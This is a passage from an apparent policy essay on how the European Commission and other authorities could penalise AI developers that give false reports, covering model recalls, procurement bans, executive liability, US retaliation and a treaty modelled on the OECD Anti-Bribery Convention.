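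For a developer with European assets the bills would change little. The Commission would collect in Dublin, where no act of Congress applies.

### Taking a model off the market

The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU without going through a foreign court. On 11 September 2026 its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a structured dialogue normally comes first, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

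On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with an age check and fuller privacy notices, so the authority got most of what it wanted without collecting any money. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to get around the block.

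Businesses rely on AI far more now, so withdrawing a model would do more harm. Suppose a developer earns €5 million a day in the EU, and its customers there would lose €15 million a day without the model. A 30-day withdrawal would cost the developer €150 million and its customers €450 million. Because its customers would lose more than it would, the developer may conclude that the Commission would not carry out its threat.

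A ban could also end the voluntary access to models that officials have depended on, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* points out.

The Commission could more credibly threaten a narrower restriction, which would stop a developer from offering a new model until it had answered questions about the old one. Few customers would depend on the new model yet, and the developer would lose sales to rivals each day the model was delayed. The legal basis is clearest once a model is on the market, so the Commission might have to act on launch day.

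### Contracts, managers and other regulators

Public buyers can refuse to buy from a company that lies. EU procurement law lets them exclude a bidder for grave professional misconduct, normally for up to three years, and the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement also permits exclusion for misconduct or false declarations. A Commission decision that a developer had misled the AI Office would be good evidence of misconduct. But the authority's own staff would lose a useful tool, and the exclusion would achieve little if ministries could still buy the same model through a cloud company.

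Managers fear personal liability more than a fine that shareholders pay. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can make a company name a senior manager responsible for answering an information request. The manager can be imprisoned for up to two years for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a false answer. The EU's AI Act has no similar provision for general-purpose models. The United States would be unlikely to extradite an executive for lying to the EU, because extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. The threat of prison therefore works mainly on executives who travel abroad.

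Threatening a foreign company's executives with criminal charges can work well. French police arrested Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, at an airport near Paris in August 2024, partly because the company had refused to give information to the authorities. Within weeks, Telegram expanded the conditions under which it would hand over users' data. In October 2025, the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers to put similar pressure on the company. But an AI company whose executives feared arrest might move its staff out of Europe, leaving officials with nobody to interview.

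Agreements between regulators avoid most of this difficulty. More than a hundred securities regulators have promised to collect evidence for each other, and a 2006 US law lets the Federal Trade Commission do so for foreign consumer protection agencies. Such agreements help an authority prove that a statement was false but seldom help it collect the fine. They also depend on the home government's willingness to cooperate, which the HOMEFRONT Act would withdraw wherever a foreign law counted as censorship.

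### Retaliation

The US government may respond to a European penalty by punishing people and companies other than the regulator that imposed it. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, the US barred entry to four campaigners and Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law. American trade officials also threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, and named the AI developer Mistral as one of them. By February, prominent Republicans were considering a law to strip EU officials of immunity from lawsuits, according to Brussels Signal's *US mulls visa bans and stripping immunity from EU officials enforcing censorship* (2026). A separate bill, Congress Docket's *No Censors on our Shores Act of 2025* (2025), would make foreign officials who censor Americans deportable.

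Retaliatory US tariffs would cost far more than the fine. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would come to roughly €5 billion a year, more than three times the maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €50 billion. A commissioner who wants to punish a false report therefore has to persuade colleagues who worry about tariffs on cars and medicines.

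The threat hasn't stopped enforcement. The Commission fined X after months of American warnings, but the threat probably makes officials prefer cases they can defend easily. A developer that lied about a hacking test would be a better target than one that disputed what counts as manipulation, because Washington would find it harder to call the penalty censorship.

### Prosecution by the home state

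The OECD and the UN can't fine a company. If a developer gave the OECD a false answer, the OECD by itself could only correct or remove it. A treaty could oblige each member state to punish its own companies for lying to a listed international body or foreign authority.

Before the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention took effect in 1999, many countries punished companies for bribing domestic officials but not foreign ones, and some made foreign bribes tax-deductible. The convention requires each party to make bribing a foreign official a crime, hold companies liable as well as individuals, and punish false accounting that conceals the bribes. The parties also review each other's laws and cases. A treaty on AI developers' reports to foreign governments could work the same way, with the OECD referring suspected lies to prosecutors in the developer's home country, who can seize records and question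 staff.

Countries have enforced the convention poorly. The anti-corruption group Transparency International rated only two of 47 exporting countries as active enforcers in 2022, down from seven in 2018. Article 5 forbids prosecutors to be influenced by their country's economic interests or its relations with another state, but governments have avoided this restriction. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE's dealings with Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to end cooperation against terrorism, and Britain's highest court upheld the decision. In February 2025 President Trump paused new American investigations into foreign bribery, saying they harmed the country's competitiveness and security. The Justice Department resumed them in June under narrower guidelines.

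Both arguments would come up in a case against a frontier developer, because its government may regard it as an economic champion and a military supplier. The United States and China seem unlikely to sign such a treaty soon, and China has never joined the Anti-Bribery Convention.

The convention has worked best when more than one country could prosecute. Siemens, a German company, paid about $1.6 billion in 2008 to settle bribery cases in Germany and the United States. American prosecutors had jurisdiction because Siemens had listed its shares in New York. A treaty on AI reports could likewise let any member state where the developer does business take over a case if the home state had not acted on it for, say, a year. The treaty could also require the OECD to publish how many cases it had referred to each country and how many had led to charges.
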